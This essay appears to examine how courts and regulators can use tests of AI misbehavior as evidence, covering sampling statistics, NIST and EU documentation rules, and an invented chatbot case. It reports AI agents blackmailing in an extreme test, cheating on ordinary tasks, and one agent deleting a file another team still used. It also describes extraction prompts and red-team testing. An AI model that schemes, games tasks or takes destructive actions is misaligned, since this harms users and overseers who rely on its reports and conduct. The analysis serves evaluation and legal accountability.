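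In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI criticize research on AI "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, a field they argue attributed too many human traits to its subjects, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptive analysis, and lacked a strong theory. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Without knowing how often Washoe combined unrelated signs, nobody could tell whether she was naming the swan or making two separate remarks.

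A researcher who builds an extreme scenario can reply that a single case proves that something is possible. If a developer promises that its agent will never blackmail anyone, one authentic run is a reason to doubt the promise, and people would have to be harmed before real use could produce a rate. The Hugging Face attack supports this reply because it showed that agents can cause real harm in a test that nobody had designed to make them attack another company. However, the attack wasn't blackmail and doesn't confirm the 96% figure.

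Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues is strongest against conclusions about a model's motives or how often it would act on them. It doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a published experiment to show that a danger was foreseeable. After Anthropic's study, a developer that gives an agent access to private email would struggle to argue that nobody could have imagined blackmail.

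### How a worst case helped Meta

Defendants can also benefit from worst-case tests. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. One of their arguments was that Llama could reproduce passages from the books, and experts for both sides tried to make it do so.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) says that Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract memorized text but couldn't get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 in 60% of tests on the model most prone to copying, and testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

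Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the claim about training, partly because these fragments were too short to matter. If experts trying hard can extract only 50 words, ordinary users are unlikely to get more. The court didn't need to know how often users received such fragments, because even a user who received one every time couldn't read a novel that way. By contrast, Getty's experiments with Stable Diffusion couldn't show that ordinary users would see watermarks, because they used prompts likely to produce them.

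A worst case found by testing is only as reliable as the search for it. Chhabria first wrote that Meta's expert "could get no model to" exceed 50 words and punctuation marks, but later wrote that Llama "will not produce more than 50 words" of any of the books. The later wording turns a test result into a prediction, which a more skilled tester might disprove. Before accepting such a limit, a court should ask how many prompts the experts tried, and of what kinds. The authors' own expert had every reason to find longer passages but found none that mattered, which helped Meta.

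The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, an official summary of the case, goes further and says the court found Llama did not regurgitate any works. That is true of whole books, but both experts had obtained fragments. The limit also applies only to copied passages. Chhabria thought the authors might have won with evidence that AI-written books would flood the market for their own, and a test for copied passages can't measure that effect.

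### What can Gray Swan's cheating rates be projected to?

Gray Swan's tracker also includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. These scores are rates rather than worst cases, but they were measured on tasks that Gray Swan's researchers wrote.

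Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the scores as percentages of scenarios. That can't be right, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so there must have been more than 125 runs. A party that relies on a score should state the total number of runs.

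The average gives each scenario equal weight, so one scenario in which an agent always cheats adds four percentage points to its score. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% could therefore mean that it cheats almost every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or that it cheats about 4% of the time in all of them. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would need the results for each scenario.

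The scores can be used to predict results in further runs of the same scenarios with the same versions and setup. They are also good evidence of large differences between models on these tasks, since chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Small differences are much less reliable. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is too close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% to show that Astra cheats less.

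Nobody can project the scores to all the work that customers give these agents, because Gray Swan did not draw the scenarios at random from that work. A score of 4.1% doesn't mean that an agent will cheat on 41 of a customer's next 1,000 tasks. It also doesn't measure how serious the cheating is. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, but that run would count the same in the score as a harmless shortcut.

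Errors in detecting cheating can also affect such rates. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the AI model that reviews each run may miss some cases. The rates are lower bounds only if the reviewer rarely mistakes honest work for cheating. UK AISI revised its reviewer several times to reduce these false alarms. But for a model that cheats in less than 1% of runs, even a few false alarms could push the reported rate above the true one.

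Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder for a developer to improve its score by training on the test, but also makes a bad score harder to challenge. If a plaintiff relied on the score in court, the developer's expert should be able to inspect the scenarios and the runs that Gray Swan counted as cheating, under a confidentiality order.

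## What should a complete file of evidence contain?

An expert who inspects an opponent's test can check only what the testers recorded. Public bodies in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have published guidance for engineers, evaluators and AI companies on what to record when testing AI models. Much of it would also help a judge, but it has little on sampling real conversations or on how a lawyer may describe a result.

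### What NIST asks for

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft of best practices for automated benchmarks. These benchmarks are sets of test questions that software grades. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff. Public comments closed on March 31.

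According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST identifies the model's own inconsistency and the choice of test questions as two sources of random variation. NIST suggests that evaluators consider reporting a result for each question as well as the average, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also notes that an assessment of a serious risk may focus on the worst case.

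The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 leading models and run each task five times, wanted NIST to go further. They recommended that evaluators report how much results vary between runs and how severe the failures are. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks in every run or on different ones each time. A company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but this doesn't work if the failures change from run to run. Repeated runs would also show a court whether the behavior in an exhibit was a fluke.

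The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommended that NIST acknowledge the non-technical people who rely on evaluation results. Judges and jurors are among them.

NIST's AI 800-3, a February 2026 report, is more useful for cross-examining an expert. NIST's *New Report*, a summary, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model misbehaves on 30 of 100 test prompts and would do exactly the same if testers ran them again. Its rate on those prompts is 30%, with no uncertainty. If testers had drawn the prompts at random from a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval for the rate across the whole collection would be about 21% to 40%. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider set of questions.

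NIST wants evaluators to state which of the two they are measuring and to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics. The assumption most worth challenging in court is usually that the test questions represent a larger set.

NIST has also drafted a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, which was open for comment until October 6 (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

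### Recording the settings that testers discarded

*Best Practice* (2026) is the closest thing to a rule on failed attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published it in July, building on NIST's draft. It recommends that outside evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should also record the model's version and provider, whether its safeguards were on, and any methods they used to get past them. If an AI model graded the answers, they should keep its logs and check its grades against human ones on a representative sample.

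The network also recommends dividing the test items into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behavior on a handful of items, refine their prompts on a second set and report results only from a third, which they don't look at until the refining is over. As a starting point, 70% to 80% of the items go into the second set and 20% to 30% into the third. Without this separation, evaluators could adjust a prompt until it worked on the same items they report, and the reported success rate would be higher than the rate on new items.

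The network's glossary describes *preregistration* (settling the method and objectives before collecting data) as best practice. In AI testing, evaluators would even draft the report of results before starting work on the model.

However, the document leaves out red teaming, the interpretation of results, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A party that alleges a rate of misbehavior needs that measurement. The advice on record-keeping would also suit these tests, but an expert shouldn't tell a court that the network's guidance covers them.

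### Random and chosen outputs in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to separating typical outputs from striking ones. It is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk.

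The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company must report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also provide any other outputs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

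Five random outputs give a regulator some protection against a company that shows only its best ones, but they're too few to establish how often the outputs are harmful. If 1% of the outputs in a test were harmful, all five would be harmless about 95% of the time. Even if 40% were harmful, all five would be harmless about 8% of the time. The regulator needs the full results to count failures, and the five outputs mainly help it judge whether the company scored them sensibly.

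The chapter's glossary, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of how a company can show its results are sound. They include a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, and human graders who work blind or report how often they agree. None of these is a fixed requirement, and the Code sets no minimum sample size or margin of error.

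The Code leaves other gaps for anyone who wants to use its reports in court:

- The company must explain how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, but the list of contents doesn't expressly include the number of attempts.
- The random samples come from the company's evaluations, not from customers' conversations.
- The company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may do so in words such as "unlikely" and "high".
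- A report of a serious incident must describe the inputs, the outputs and any failed safeguards, but not how much people used the model.

Companies that sign the Code must keep incident records for at least five years, and documentation of the model and its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Neither requirement covers conversations unconnected with an incident, so a company could follow the Code fully and still have no logs for a court to sample.

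### A regulator's case in three parts

Suppose that a consumer protection agency is investigating a chatbot that sometimes tells users to stop taking prescribed medicine. The agency counts a conversation as a violation if the chatbot recommends stopping without telling the user to ask a doctor first. The company has 50 million stored conversations from June 2026. (The case is invented.)

**Random sample.** The agency draws 200,000 conversations at random and finds 8 violations. That is a rate of 0.004%, or about 2,000 violations across all 50 million conversations. Because the count is so small, the expert should calculate the interval from the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary by chance. For a count of 8, the 95% limits are about 3.45 and 15.76. Dividing these limits by 200,000 gives a rate between 0.0017% and 0.0079%, or about 860 to 3,940 violations in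 the month. The simpler formula from the Concord case would give 0.0012% to 0.0068%, which is too low at both ends.

In a targeted search, software flags 5,000 conversations from June that mention a medicine along with phrases such as "stop taking". Reviewers read them all and confirm 1,200 violations, so June had at least that many. The search alone can't show how many it missed.

**Adversarial test.** Two experienced testers receive 100 tasks, each describing a patient and a medicine. They use an ordinary customer account with all safeguards on and spend up to four hours on each task. They obtain a violation in 30 tasks.

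Each result supports one kind of statement and is easy to turn into another:

| Evidence | A supported statement | An unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | "We found 8 violations in 200,000 random conversations from June. We estimate about 2,000 among all 50 million, with a 95% confidence interval of 860 to 3,940." | "The chatbot committed only eight violations in June." |
| Targeted search | "We searched for likely violations and confirmed 1,200 in June's stored conversations. There may be more." | "The chatbot gives this advice in 24% of conversations about medicine." |
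| Adversarial test | "Two experienced testers with up to four hours per task obtained a violation in 30 of 100 tasks." | "The chatbot gives this advice 30% of the time." |

The 24% is the share of flagged conversations that were violations, so it measures how accurate the filter was. If the filter had flagged twice as many conversations and found the same 1,200 violations, the figure would be 12%, even with the same chatbot. Reading the 30% as a rate in ordinary use would be a bigger mistake, since it would imply 15 million violations in June. The company can also misuse the test by announcing that its safeguards hold up 70% of the time. The other 70 tasks show only that these two testers didn't succeed within four hours.

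### Combining the parts without mixing them

The agency can use the first two results together. The search proves there were at least 1,200 violations, which is more than the random sample's lower limit of 860. If both reviews used the same definition and the same 50 million conversations, the agency can narrow its range to between 1,200 and 3,940. It shouldn't add the 1,200 to the estimated 2,000, because the estimate already includes those violations.

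The agency should also check how many of the 8 violations in the random sample the search had found. If there were 2,000 violations in total, the search found 60% of them and would probably have caught about five of the eight. The chance that it would miss all eight is about 1 in 1,500, so if it did, the agency should suspect that the two sets of reviewers had applied different definitions or that the filter had missed a whole category of violation.

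For penalties, the best estimate is 2,000 violations, or at most $5 million at California's limit of $2,500 each. An agency that followed Medicare's cautious practice would use the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval, which is about 1,160 violations, or at most $2.9 million. The 1,200 violations confirmed by the targeted search would support slightly more, up to $3 million, and the company would have no sampling error to dispute. The search also identifies conversations whose users may need a warning, which an estimate can't do.

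The adversarial test is evidence of whether the safeguards were adequate and how dangerous the advice can become, but it adds nothing to the count of violations. Eight randomly sampled violations are too few to show the range of severity. If one violation in 20 put someone's life at risk, a random sample of eight would include no such case about two thirds of the time.

The same separation should apply to the exhibits. The agency could show the court all eight violations from the random sample, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing among them, and then a few of the worst from the search. It should label each page with its origin, for example: "Found by targeted search. Agency lawyers chose this as one of the 10 most serious of 1,200 confirmed violations." A juror who returns to the page during deliberations would then see how the example was selected.

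### The record behind each part

A complete file needs nine entries for each part of the evidence. Here is how the agency might fill them in:

| Record | Random sample | Targeted search | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often violations occurred | At least this many occurred | Testers could obtain violations with this effort |
| Population | 50 million stored conversations | The same 50 million | None; 100 written tasks |
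| Period | June 2026 | June 2026 | August 10–28, 2026 |
| Version | Both versions in use that month, recorded for each conversation | Same | The later June version, safeguards on |
| Selection rule | Random numbers | Medicine names plus listed phrases | A pharmacist wrote the tasks before testing began |
| Denominator | 200,000 conversations | 5,000 flagged conversations | 100 tasks; 9,400 prompts |
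| Labeling rules | Written definition; two readers, working separately | Same | Same |
| Exclusions | 4 million deleted or temporary chats | Same | 6 further tasks, lost to a software fault |
| Who chose the exhibits | Nobody; all 8 shown | Agency lawyers chose 10 of 1,200 | Testers chose 3 of 30 |

The other side can use the entry for exclusions to work out how much the missing cases could matter. The success rate would have been 28% (30 in 106) if all six lost tasks had failed and 34% if all had succeeded, so the company can't fairly claim that the software fault changed the result much. The 4 million missing chats are a bigger problem, because they would add about 480 violations if their violation rate were three times that of the stored conversations.

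Without the version entry, a court or regulator could count an old version's violations against its replacement. Suppose the company replaced the model on June 15 and seven of the eight violations in June came before then. The monthly total would still be a fair estimate of past violations, but weak support for an order against the current version.

Besides the summary table, the other side needs the underlying material: the random numbers, the search phrases, the instructions to the readers, their labels before anyone resolved disagreements, and the full logs of the adversarial test. It can then repeat the draw or relabel a few hundred conversations instead of arguing about whether to trust the agency. The network's guidance to keep discarded settings applies here too. If the testers spent a week practicing on other tasks before they began the 100, the stated effort should include that week.

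A private plaintiff may be unable to fill in every entry. Someone with a single screenshot knows the date and the prompt but probably not the exact version, and has no count of the responses the screenshot was drawn from. That plaintiff can write "unknown" and still prove the event happened. An unknown entry should limit what the plaintiff may claim, but shouldn't by itself exclude the screenshot.

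### Agreeing on the method before seeing the results

Many of these entries involve choices that can change the answer. Suppose a strict definition of a violation gives 5 hits in the agency's random sample, the definition the agency actually used gives 8, and a broad one gives 14. The projected totals would be 1,250, 2,000 and 3,500 violations. Each definition may be defensible, but a party that chooses after seeing these numbers will naturally pick the one that helps it.

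The easiest protection is a plan that one party writes before it sees any results. The plan should contain the definition, the sample size and the method of calculation, and cover what happens if the sample contains too few hits. The party can file it with the court or send it to its opponent, so that nobody can later dispute the date. This doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, but a plan can be biased from the start, and a party could write several plans, carry them all out and reveal only one. The party should therefore state that it ran no other study of the same question, or list the ones it ran.

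A *joint protocol*, in which both sides agree to the plan, reduces the risk of a biased design, because each side has a reason to look for tricks in the other's proposals. It also limits later complaints, as Getty found when it challenged the size of a sample it had agreed to. But a method that is fair to both sides can still be inaccurate, and negotiating it can take months, during which the company may retire the model or delete logs.

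A court can instead appoint its own expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, and both sides may question the expert before and at trial. A neutral expert is especially useful when the logs are sensitive, because the expert can draw and label the sample without giving the conversations to the opposing party. In civil cases, the parties usually share the cost in proportions the judge decides. The main drawback is that a jury may defer to the court's expert even when that expert has made a mistake, so the parties still need the expert's labels and calculations.

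These methods work well together. Each side should commit to a plan before any test it runs alone, since that takes almost no effort. For a sample of the company's logs, a joint protocol is the best first choice if both sides have competent statisticians. If they can't agree by a deadline, or if one side can't afford an expert, the judge has good reason to appoint one. A joint protocol is harder to arrange for the adversarial test because plaintiffs may not want to reveal their methods to a company that could block them. Sealing the plan until after the test would address most of that concern.

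### What if only the company has the logs?

Requiring random samples may favor AI companies, because they hold the conversation logs. An injured user has only the conversations from one account, and an outside researcher can run only as many prompts as the budget allows. If courts refused to hear evidence of misbehavior without a random sample, a company could defeat most claims by keeping its logs private. It could also publish flattering misbehavior rates that nobody else could check.

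This objection is right about who can measure a rate, but it is not a reason to drop the labels. A researcher doesn't need access to any logs to report sending 400 prompts and getting 12 dangerous answers. The unfairness arises only if a court demands a rate before the plaintiff could obtain one. At the start of a case, authentic examples and honestly described tests should be enough to justify access to the logs. A court should require a rate later, and only for claims that depend on one.

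An evaluator with access to the model could carry out the agency's adversarial test but not its random sample, because that access doesn't include users' conversations. Companies that sign the EU Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. As Samwald and colleagues explain, the companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The duty to give access doesn't apply to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

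Researchers can ask users to donate their chats, which people can usually save or export. But volunteers are likely to differ from other users, and someone who had a bad experience has more reason to take part. Donated chats are therefore closer to a targeted search than to a random sample.

Regulators have stronger tools. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, including by requesting information and access to models. In a US lawsuit, a plaintiff can ask the judge to order production of a random sample, as the music publishers did in the Concord case. This answers the objection most directly, because both sides then work from the same conversations.

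Production comes too late if the company has already deleted the logs. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, but it may be unclear when that duty begins or which of several billion conversations are relevant. A plaintiff should ask early that the company preserve a random pool of conversations, like the one the judge ordered for Claude. The company could keep, say, one in a hundred conversations from the disputed period, chosen by random numbers, along with every conversation its filters had flagged. In the agency's case, the random pool would hold 500,000 conversations.

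If a company fails to preserve evidence it should have kept, a court can sometimes draw an *adverse inference* and assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the company. For electronic records, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) allows this only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. If the company was merely careless but the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The rule is stricter than *Mt. Clemens*, which let workers rely on a reasonable estimate because their employer had kept no proper records.

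An inference should also be proportionate. Suppose the company had carelessly deleted another 10 million conversations from June. The judge could let the agency's expert assume a violation rate at the upper limit of the interval, 0.0079%, which would add about 790 violations, rather than count every deleted conversation as one. If the company had deleted them on purpose, the judge could justify a much harsher assumption, but the expert should still label it as a consequence of the deletion, not a measurement.

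### Cost, privacy and the size of the request

Companies have fair objections too. The agency's random sample contains 199,992 conversations without a violation, and many of them may concern illness, work or family. The users who wrote them aren't parties to the case and didn't agree to let an agency read them. Spending one minute on each conversation in the sample would take more than 3,300 hours, and a company that faces 50 lawsuits might have to repeat the process 50 times.

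A court can reduce the intrusion without giving up the sample. The courts in the OpenAI litigation relied on removing identifying details and on a protective order. A judge could go further and have a neutral reviewer label the conversations on the company's own computers. The company would then hand over only the counts, the confirmed violations and a small random selection of the other conversations, which both sides could check for violations the reviewer missed. This gives the plaintiff less freedom to look for unexpected problems, so it suits a case with a settled definition of a violation better than one in which the plaintiff is still finding out what went wrong.

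The sample can also start small. The court could then narrow the agency's range by ordering four times as many conversations, 800,000 in all. If the rate stayed the same, the sample would contain 32 violations, and the range would shrink from 860–3,940 to about 1,370–2,820. The extra review could be justified if every violation carries a penalty. It would be hard to justify if the only question is whether violations were more common than one in 10,000 conversations, because the first sample's upper limit is already below that rate.

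Several plaintiffs could share one sample if their claims concern the same chatbot and period. The neutral reviewer would store the randomly sampled conversations and relabel them for each new definition. The company would pay for only one draw, fewer people would handle users' conversations, and a plaintiff who couldn't afford a large study could still get a rate. Each court would have to check that the shared sample covers the period and users in the claim before it.
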